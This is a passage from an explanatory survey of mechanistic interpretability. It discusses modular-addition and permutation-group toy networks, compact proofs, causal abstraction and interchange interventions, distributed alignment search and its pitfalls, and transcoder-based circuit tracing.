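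This seems right when developers can test the cases they care about and undo an edit that fails. They still need evidence, but of a different kind: comparisons with simpler methods, checks for side effects, and tests of whether the control lasts and works in varied conditions. A method that passes these tests is worth using for the tested purpose, whatever its mechanism.

Researchers who take the pragmatic view give up a reason to expect success on inputs unlike those they tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers need causal assumptions to say when results on a test task should carry over. Tan and colleagues found that performance on the original prompts was a useful but imperfect guide to performance on changed ones. Testing more kinds of prompts helps, but not with attacks that nobody has invented yet, and knowing the mechanism matters most for those.

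Monitoring a model also requires more than the ability to control it. Wang and Veitch point out that if edits at many unrelated heads can change how truthful a model is, watching one of those heads won't reliably detect a change. A developer could make the model more truthful by editing one head and still miss a later loss of truthfulness that came through another.

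## Evidence from reverse-engineering small networks

To learn how a network works when nobody is steering or editing it, researchers can try to derive an algorithm from its weights and then test whether the network follows it. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve detectors in an image classifier. The most complete attempts use much smaller networks, each trained on one mathematical task for which every right answer is known. These studies are the field's strongest evidence about mechanisms, but researchers have still disagreed about what those mechanisms are.

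### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but became accurate on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

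The network has an embedding for each number from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to these embeddings, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k goes through k cycles as the numbers run from 0 to 112, and there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embeddings contained substantial amounts of only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

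A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency together place the numbers on a circle. If w = 2πk/p, the number a sits at the angle wa, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network can do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

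cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which is highest for the right answer. For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them in its final weights.

Suppose p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. With a frequency of 1, the score for each c is cos(2π(8 − c)/7). The table adds a second frequency to show why the network uses several.

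| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Adding a second frequency lowers the score of the closest wrong answers from 62% to 20% of the right answer's score. The second frequency matters more for larger moduli. With a modulus of 113 and only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score about 99.8% as much as the right one, so a tiny error could change the result.

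### Testing the algorithm

The trigonometric identities imply patterns that a network would be unlikely to show by accident. For example, cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) must appear in equal amounts with opposite signs. At frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 of one and −43.6 of the other. They also found that the weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance in activity along these directions.

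The researchers edited the network and measured its loss, which is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all of the probability to the right answers.

| Edit | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
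| Remove the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

These ablations are more informative than most because the algorithm specified what to remove and what to keep. The formulas are especially good evidence because the network stays just as accurate when most of the neurons' activity is replaced with values calculated from them. However, 79 neurons did not fit the formulas well enough to replace. The formulas also don't explain how the neurons produce their outputs. A ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, and it isn't obvious how that yields products of waves.

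Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to investigate grokking, which partly meets Hacking's requirement that experimenters use a thing to study something else. They measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and without them. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, as the network lost what it had memorised.

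### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they fixed the attention to treat all positions alike. This network also reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that it used a different algorithm.

They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the *clock*. It has to multiply waves together, which adjustable attention can do. Their alternative, the *pizza*, needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or pizza slice, the midpoint is on. The resulting score is approximately

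|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two points are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. With p = 7 and a frequency of 1, these pairs all have the answer 1:

| Pair | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
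| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they reduced its embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula only about 75%. Its accuracy also fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference.

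Checking the two complete networks' answers could not have revealed this, because all the answers were correct. Deleting frequencies would have shown that the circles matter, but not whether a network used the clock or the pizza algorithm, because both need those frequencies. The single-circle test worked because Zhong and colleagues had these two algorithms in mind and knew which pairs each would handle poorly.

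Many networks fit neither description. Zhong and colleagues found that only about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and that between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. They left the rest for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs all follow the same general plan. This plan resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder picks out a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a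 wave that is positive for some numbers and negative for others also picks out a set. Several waves together can single out the answer.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found roughly that growth in trained networks. They also replaced every neuron in MLPs of up to four layers with fitted waves and kept perfect accuracy. They compare the overall algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. In their view, the clock and the pizza can therefore both be correct descriptions of how particular networks implement it.

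Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs in practice. They downloaded the example clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs. For the frequency they examined in each network, these inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that midpoints make. They also trained hundreds of networks, and those with fixed attention were very similar to those with adjustable attention.

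They support this with a theorem. If the input to each neuron is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, with suitably symmetrical timing, the clock's representation cannot occur there. The theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, because a sum of separate waves contains no products. The argument therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the assumption. Most first-layer neurons fit it closely, and the fit improves in wider networks.

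Some of the conflict with Nanda and colleagues comes from measuring at different points in the network. They fitted products of waves to the neurons' activity after the ReLU, while the 2025 papers fitted sums of waves to the inputs before it. A ReLU can produce products from sums, so the two findings could both be true. But Nanda and colleagues also found products in the output of two attention heads, and attention comes before the ReLU. A shared first layer also doesn't by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues' two networks differed so much in how their outputs depended on a − b. All these networks seem to add by combining waves of a few frequencies, but it is still unclear whether any of them multiplies the waves before the ReLU.

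Newer work extends the general description to other tasks and architectures. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) represents each number as a point on a circle in the complex plane, where multiplying two points adds their angles:

e^(2πiqx/p) × e^(2πiqy/p) = e^(2πiq(x + y)/p)

It uses the same idea to predict how networks should arrange numbers for other tasks, such as modular multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answers. Like the account based on remainders, the formula for points on a circle describes what a network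 computes but not how its neurons compute it.

### A dispute over rearrangements

Researchers had a similar disagreement about a harder task. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and together they form a group that mathematicians call S₅.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the clock algorithm. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes the proposed algorithm as follows. The network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and chooses the rearrangement that best matches the product. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network in 2024 and proposed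 a different explanation. According to Wu and colleagues, Stander's group found that each neuron's input weights treat all the rearrangements in a block, called a *coset*, alike. One block might contain all 24 rearrangements that put object 1 in place 2. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined rearrangement is in the block, and otherwise the neuron can make answers outside the block more likely.

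Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the two proposed mechanisms mutually inconsistent. The observations behind them are compatible, even if the full algorithms are not. Wu and colleagues found both patterns in all the networks they examined, and proved that any set of input weights with both patterns must have the form their account predicts. They think the earlier papers described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together.

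A simplified version of their account gives each of the five places a different number, for example 0.9, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.6. One neuron checks whether object 1 ends up in place 2. If the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 4, one input is −0.4. If the second fills place 2 from place 4, the other input is also −0.4, so the difference is zero and the neuron stays inactive. If the second fills place 2 from place 3 instead, the difference is −0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.3, so the neuron becomes active and lowers the score of every answer that puts object 1 in place 2.

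There are 25 such neurons, one for each combination of object and place. None of them lowers the right answer's score, because a neuron is inactive whenever its object ends up in its place. A wrong answer puts at least two objects in the wrong places, and because the five numbers are all different, at least one active neuron lowers that answer's score.

Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional matrix representation of S₅ far more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. On this account, the common representation needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

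### Proof as a test of understanding

Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the explanation could not hold, and got qualitatively similar results. Different results could have counted against the explanation, but the actual results gave it little support.

Wu and colleagues therefore used *compact proofs*, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than trying every input. To find such a proof for S₅, a computer program does the following:

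1. It builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a minimum for how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong answer.
3. It calculates a maximum for how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that would reduce this lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

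If the lead is 5 and the scores can differ by at most 3, the real network must give the right answer. If they can differ by 6, the real network may still be right, but the program can't count that pair. A false explanation makes the idealised network a poor match for the real one, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false.

The explanation reduces the computation needed because it reveals symmetries. In Wu and colleagues' idealised network, the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so the program needs to check only one pair. For a network with m neurons and a group with n elements, the number of steps is proportional to mn³ for trying every input and to mn² for the compact proof.

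They applied this test to 100 networks trained on S₅. Trying all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed that the networks were perfectly accurate. The proof based on cosets could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. The proof based on Wu and colleagues' explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was near-perfect for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest.

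Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks, for example, the numbers assigned to the places differed between neurons, and these networks also had a higher loss. Among the 55 networks without a known departure from the explanation, the average guarantee was 91.7%. However, Wu and colleagues identified the departures by examining networks where the proof had failed, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how much they understood.

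A low guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for one, because a low guarantee may result from how researchers translated the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when translating the coset explanation. The 0% result therefore shows only that this proof did not yield a guarantee from the observations about cosets, not that the observations were wrong. A high guarantee shows that the real weights are close enough to the proposed mechanism for it to account for the right answers, which the interventions had not established, although another explanation could do equally well.

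Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reflect many qualities of a good explanation, such as accuracy and simplicity. An ablation study measures how well an explanation fits the network but doesn't directly measure whether the explanation is simpler than the network.

### From small networks to large ones

All these studies benefited from conditions that are rare in larger networks. Mathematicians had already developed the concepts the researchers needed, such as Fourier transforms and cosets, but there is no comparable theory of refusal. Nanda and colleagues point out that analysing their network took a lot of manual work even though it solved its task with a single circuit, and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks.

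Proofs also become much harder. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can try them all. A compact proof could in principle avoid trying each one, but it would require a bound on how much the explanation differs from the real network across all those prompts. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound for about half of their networks, even though each had only one hidden layer. Proofs are also least necessary for the small networks, since anyone can check all 14,400 pairs in about two seconds.

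Researchers disagree more about what to infer from small cases than about whether they are useful. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think that simple, exactly solvable settings provide intuition about realistic networks. But they expect a theory that works for realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If so, some findings from small networks may not hold for realistic ones.

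Even modest changes to a network may alter its mechanism. By Zhong and colleagues' measures, widening a network while leaving its attention setting unchanged could switch it from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm. So a developer who had established the mechanism in a small model could be wrong about a larger one of the same design. If McCracken and colleagues are right, both models would follow the same general plan, but she could not predict from that plan alone which pairs of numbers a damaged network would get wrong.

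## Evidence from matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can test by experiment whether a large language model follows a proposed algorithm, though they cannot yet prove from its weights how the model works. They change a value inside the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether both give the same answer. The method rests on *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted the theory to neural networks and set it out in general form in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

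### The same change in two places

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the third separately and then combines the results. A researcher can test this in four steps:

1. She writes the hypothesis as an algorithm for the input [a, b, c], with a variable for each intermediate value: S = a + b and w = c. The output is S + w.
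2. She proposes a map from the variables to parts of the network, for example that one neuron plays the role of S and another the role of w.
3. She swaps a value in the algorithm. For [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], S is 9 and the output is 15. Running the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] with S set to 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14.
4. She makes the same swap in the network by copying the first neuron's activation from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. The network should also output 14.

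Geiger and colleagues call this swap an *interchange intervention*. In the network, it is simply activation patching, but the algorithm now specifies exactly what the result should be. Other results would point to other explanations:

| Output after the swap | What the copied neuron might carry |
|---|---|
| 9 | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 12 | The sum of the last two numbers |
| 14 | The sum of the first two numbers |
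| 15 | The sum of all three numbers |

An output of 12 would also fit a neuron that carries only the first number, since 4 + 3 + 5 is 12. One pair of inputs therefore provides only weak evidence, and the researcher has to repeat the test with many pairs.

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = swaps with matching outputs / swaps tested

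*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% as an exact abstraction and anything lower as an approximate one. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may reach its answers differently from the algorithm.

Some fairly high scores are weak evidence. If a variable has two equally common values, two random inputs share the same value about half the time, and swapping that variable between them should leave the output unchanged. In a network that answers correctly, swapping a neuron with no role also leaves the output unchanged, so the neuron passes all of those tests and scores at least 50%.

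### Learning the map

A variable may be spread across several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold the mixtures 0.6S − 0.8w and 0.8S + 0.6w. Their activations are (−1.6, 6.2) for [1, 3, 5] and (0.6, 10.8) for [4, 5, 6]. Copying either neuron's activation from the second input to the first changes both S and w. If the researcher first rotates the axes, she recovers S = 4 and w = 5 for the first input. She can then replace the 4 with 9, the second input's value of S, keep the 5 and rotate back, which gives (1.4, 10.2). A network that decodes both mixtures correctly then outputs 14.

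*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Let h be a layer's activations and φ an invertible map, so that

z = φ(h).

The researcher replaces some coordinates of z with the source input's values and then applies the inverse map, φ⁻¹, to get new activations. She chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. Training then adjusts φ, but not the network, until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Finally, she measures IIA on new swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many coordinates a variable needs, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

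DAS is trained on the algorithm's answers, so it may create the behaviour instead of finding it, as the trained edits at randomly chosen heads can. This is more likely when φ is more flexible.

### A map that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on φ, a perfect match exists between almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. They make five assumptions:

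- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
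- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but earlier work suggests it usually holds in practice.

Every input produces distinct activations, so the map in the proof can encode the whole input in every coordinate of z. Any single coordinate then determines the value of every variable. A swap puts the source input's code in one coordinate and leaves the base input's code in the others. Together, the two codes determine what the algorithm would output. No input produces this mixture, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network produce the algorithm's output.

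Even if the network adds the last two numbers first, the codebook can still match it to the algorithm that adds the first two. For the mixture of [4, 5, 6] and [1, 3, 5], the codebook contains an activation that makes the network output 14. All the arithmetic is already built into the codebook, so the network only converts an activation into an answer.

Checking for unnatural activations might not reveal this problem, because the chosen activation could be extremely close to the one for [1, 3, 10], which also gives 14. Grant and colleagues' concern about activations outside the natural range is therefore a separate problem.

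### Matches in untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried DAS with three kinds of map: single neurons, rotations, and an invertible neural network that can transform activations nonlinearly.

The first task was to decide whether two comparisons have the same result. The input is four short lists of numbers, and the answer is "true" if the first two lists match and the last two also match, or if neither pair does. Where the network appeared to hold the separate results of the comparisons depended on the choice of map. With rotations, IIA for an algorithm that makes both comparisons separately fell sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the separate results are no longer present there. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also scored over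 80% on a network with random weights.

The second task, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, was to choose between two names. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Of the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. With the flexible map, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect even for models with random weights.

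These networks violate the theorem's last assumption, because they can't do the task. They can still score 100% because IIA covers only runs with swaps, in which the map can supply the right answer. If the source were the base input itself, an invertible map would change nothing and an untrained model would give its usual wrong answer, but random sampling rarely selects such a pair. Researchers should report the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA. An IIA higher than the accuracy suggests that some of the skill comes from the map, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes found this gap even with rotations.

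For one algorithm, which copies the first list of numbers and does everything else in a single step, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map, no better than guessing. The flexible map could reach over 99% on a training set of 1,000 swaps, but not on one of 1.28 million. The maps that the theorem proves exist may therefore be too complicated to learn in some cases.

### Many explanations of one small network

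Even simple maps can allow several algorithms to match a network perfectly. For example, a network might store a, b and c in three neurons and add them at the end. Copying the first two neurons from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, which is what an algorithm that computes a + b first predicts. Copying the last two gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, which is what an algorithm that computes b + c first predicts. Both algorithms score 100% on every pair of inputs, although the network never computes either intermediate sum.

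Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) looked for such alternatives systematically. They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough that they could list every possible circuit. In one search, they looked for circuits that work on their own, then for ways to read those circuits' neurons as logic gates. In the other, they started with algorithms and looked for neurons that could correspond to each variable.

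| What they counted | Test it had to pass | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Gives the right answers with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | The neurons' activations fit the gates | 45,543 |
| Placements of two chosen algorithms | IIA of 100% | 159 |

Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading.

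These totals overstate how many real rivals there are. The first two tests are weaker than those in many circuit studies, since a circuit that works alone may not be the one the full network uses, and a reading can fit the activations without passing any swap. Some of the algorithms are also nearly the same. In another network, four of the 56 formulas for XOR had perfect placements. One uses "A or B" and "not both", and a second uses their opposites, "neither" and "both", so the two fit the same neurons with the labels reversed. The other two repeat a step unnecessarily. All four express "at least one, but not both", so the real disagreement in that network is about which neurons carry it out.

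Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several functions at once, though the decline stopped at about four functions. This gives some hope for larger models, whose neurons are shared among many tasks. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Limiting the maps

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This blocks the codebook, because a rotation applies the same rule to every activation and cannot look each one up separately. The experiments also give this restriction some support. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, while IIA with the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they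 cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

The restriction assumes that the network represents variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. It also says that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. That may be partly because researchers have mostly searched with linear maps.

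Linear maps can also produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show with a thought experiment. A model writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Somebody adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. To put numbers on this, let the activations be (gender, number), with −2 for masculine, 2 for feminine, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). If a researcher copies only the part along the diagonal (1, 1) from the second sentence into the first, she gets

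(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1),

and the model writes "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing.

Unlike the patching illusion, this swap gives an ordinary value to a direction the model uses all the time. The 2026 paper calls the result a *parasite feature*. It reports that DAS found such features in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

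A swap between two sentences about women would expose the false match in the thought experiment. Their gender values are the same, so the model still writes "is", whereas the false algorithm gives "are" for every woman. This works only because the false algorithm and the model give different answers in ordinary use. The swap would not detect a parasite feature in an algorithm that normally gives the same answers as the model.

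Limiting the maps does not produce a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons, without any learned rotation, and still found 159 placements.

### Testing on new inputs

If the map works like a codebook, it should fail on names it has never seen. In their main experiments on names, Sutter and colleagues tested the map on new sentences that could contain familiar names, and the map also matched the untrained models to the algorithm. When they tested it on only new names, the untrained 410-million-parameter model no longer matched. For the trained model, the flexible map still matched perfectly and the rotation still did reasonably well.

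The same kind of map succeeded on one network and failed on the other, which is strong evidence that the two matches differed. This also shows that a standard test set isn't enough, and that the researcher has to change whatever the map could have memorised, which here was the names.

The theorem still holds, since it guarantees a single perfect map for all inputs, including new ones. The name test only makes it unlikely that training would find such a map by memorising examples. Parasite features are harder to exclude with this test, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects in general will also work for nouns that were not used to train the map.

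There is almost nothing new to test for XOR. It has four possible inputs, which make only 16 pairs of base and source, and the 159 placements had already passed the test on every pair.

### Preferring simpler accounts

Researchers could also choose the simplest map or the smallest circuit that does well enough, but they would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. If a rotation scores 90% and a complicated map scores 99%, the rotation may have missed part of the variable, or the complicated map may have added something that isn't in the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same dispute about probes and never settled it.

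In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one explanation. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Small circuits are easier to understand, but training doesn't necessarily favour circuits that people can easily understand.

Simplicity is more useful for comparing networks than for choosing between explanations of one network. In the largest Pythia model, the simpler of the flexible maps reached perfect scores only as training progressed. If a map of fixed complexity matches the trained model but not an untrained copy, training must have made the variable easier to find. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, but, as with probes, it cannot show that the network uses the variable.

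### Accepting several explanations

The last option is to stop looking for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They add that researchers who take the pragmatic view of interpretability don't need a unique explanation.

Several explanations of the same behavior can be accepted together when they are equivalent for the purpose at hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. A claim about what those circuits compute could then be sound, even though it would be wrong to call any one of them the only circuit for the task.

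*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. It varied reasonable choices in the analysis as well as the inputs, so the two results may both be right. Researchers therefore have to test whether their alternatives are equivalent. The number of alternatives may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

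Some algorithms that seem to be rivals are rough descriptions of the same thing. In the network that stores three numbers separately, both addition algorithms pass every test at their own level of detail. Copying only the second neuron from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. The supposed variable "a + b" is therefore two separate numbers, which is why both algorithms fit.

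Geiger and colleagues found a similar case in a trained network. DAS gave a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". When they examined its parts, they found it broke down into the identities of the two words. A variable for whether two inputs were equal did not break down this way, so the same check can support the original description.

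Correct interpretations of the same network unavoidably differ in detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that choosing coarser variables gives other correct interpretations. Both addition algorithms are correct in this sense, but a researcher who claimed that the network computes a + b before it uses c would still be wrong.

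### What a match establishes

A match establishes a mechanism only relative to stated limits on the map. Suppose a researcher allows only rotations of one layer, fixes the number of coordinates in advance and gets an IIA of 98% for the algorithm S + w. The result holds for numbers she did not use to train the map, and the same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the network. She can then claim that some rotation of that layer makes some of its coordinates behave like S under the swaps she tested. She hasn't ruled out that another algorithm would do as well.

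*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions may not reveal where the detailed model represents each variable. To support her claim about a specific location, she has to say which groups of coordinates correspond to which variables and test alternative groupings.

The claim that the unmodified network uses S needs further evidence. A parasite feature combines one direction that tracks S with another that affects the output, so the researcher should test the two separately. In the gender example, copying only the gender value gives (2, −1), and the verb doesn't change. If the direction that tracks S has no effect by itself, she should withdraw the claim, however high the IIA is.

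If developers later retrain the network, she should first test the old map without adjusting it, because a newly trained map might match the retrained network even if the mechanism had changed. If the old map fails, the network may have changed how it adds, or it may only have moved S to a different direction. She would need new experiments to tell which.

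## Evidence from feature circuits in large language models

Matching a network to an algorithm requires a candidate algorithm, and researchers don't have one for most of what a large language model does. Researchers who study feature circuits instead break the model's activity into features, measure how strongly the features influence one another on a single prompt, and use the resulting diagram to form a hypothesis. They then test the hypothesis by changing features in the model itself.

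### Building a readable stand-in

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as b + Dz, where b is a constant, the columns of D are the feature directions and z lists how active each feature is. The approximation always leaves something out, which complicates edits. Suppose h is (5, 3), and a single feature accounts for (4, 0) of it. A researcher who switches the feature off and inserts the new reconstruction gets (0, 0), so she has also deleted the unexplained (1, 3). The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes an edit that keeps the error:

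h_new = h + D(z_new − z)

This gives (1, 3), and any change in the output then comes from removing the feature's contribution.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the network computes the next ones. That computation usually passes through an MLP, where a typical feature involves many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored *transcoders* as a way to make this computation easier to trace. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to produce an MLP's output from its input with only a few units active at a time, and those units serve as the features.

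Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these *cross-layer transcoders* for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt, adding *error nodes* for whatever the transcoders missed and copying the original's attention patterns and rescaling factors. These corrections guarantee that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

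With attention fixed, the input to each feature t is a simple sum over the earlier nodes s:

input to t = Σ (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

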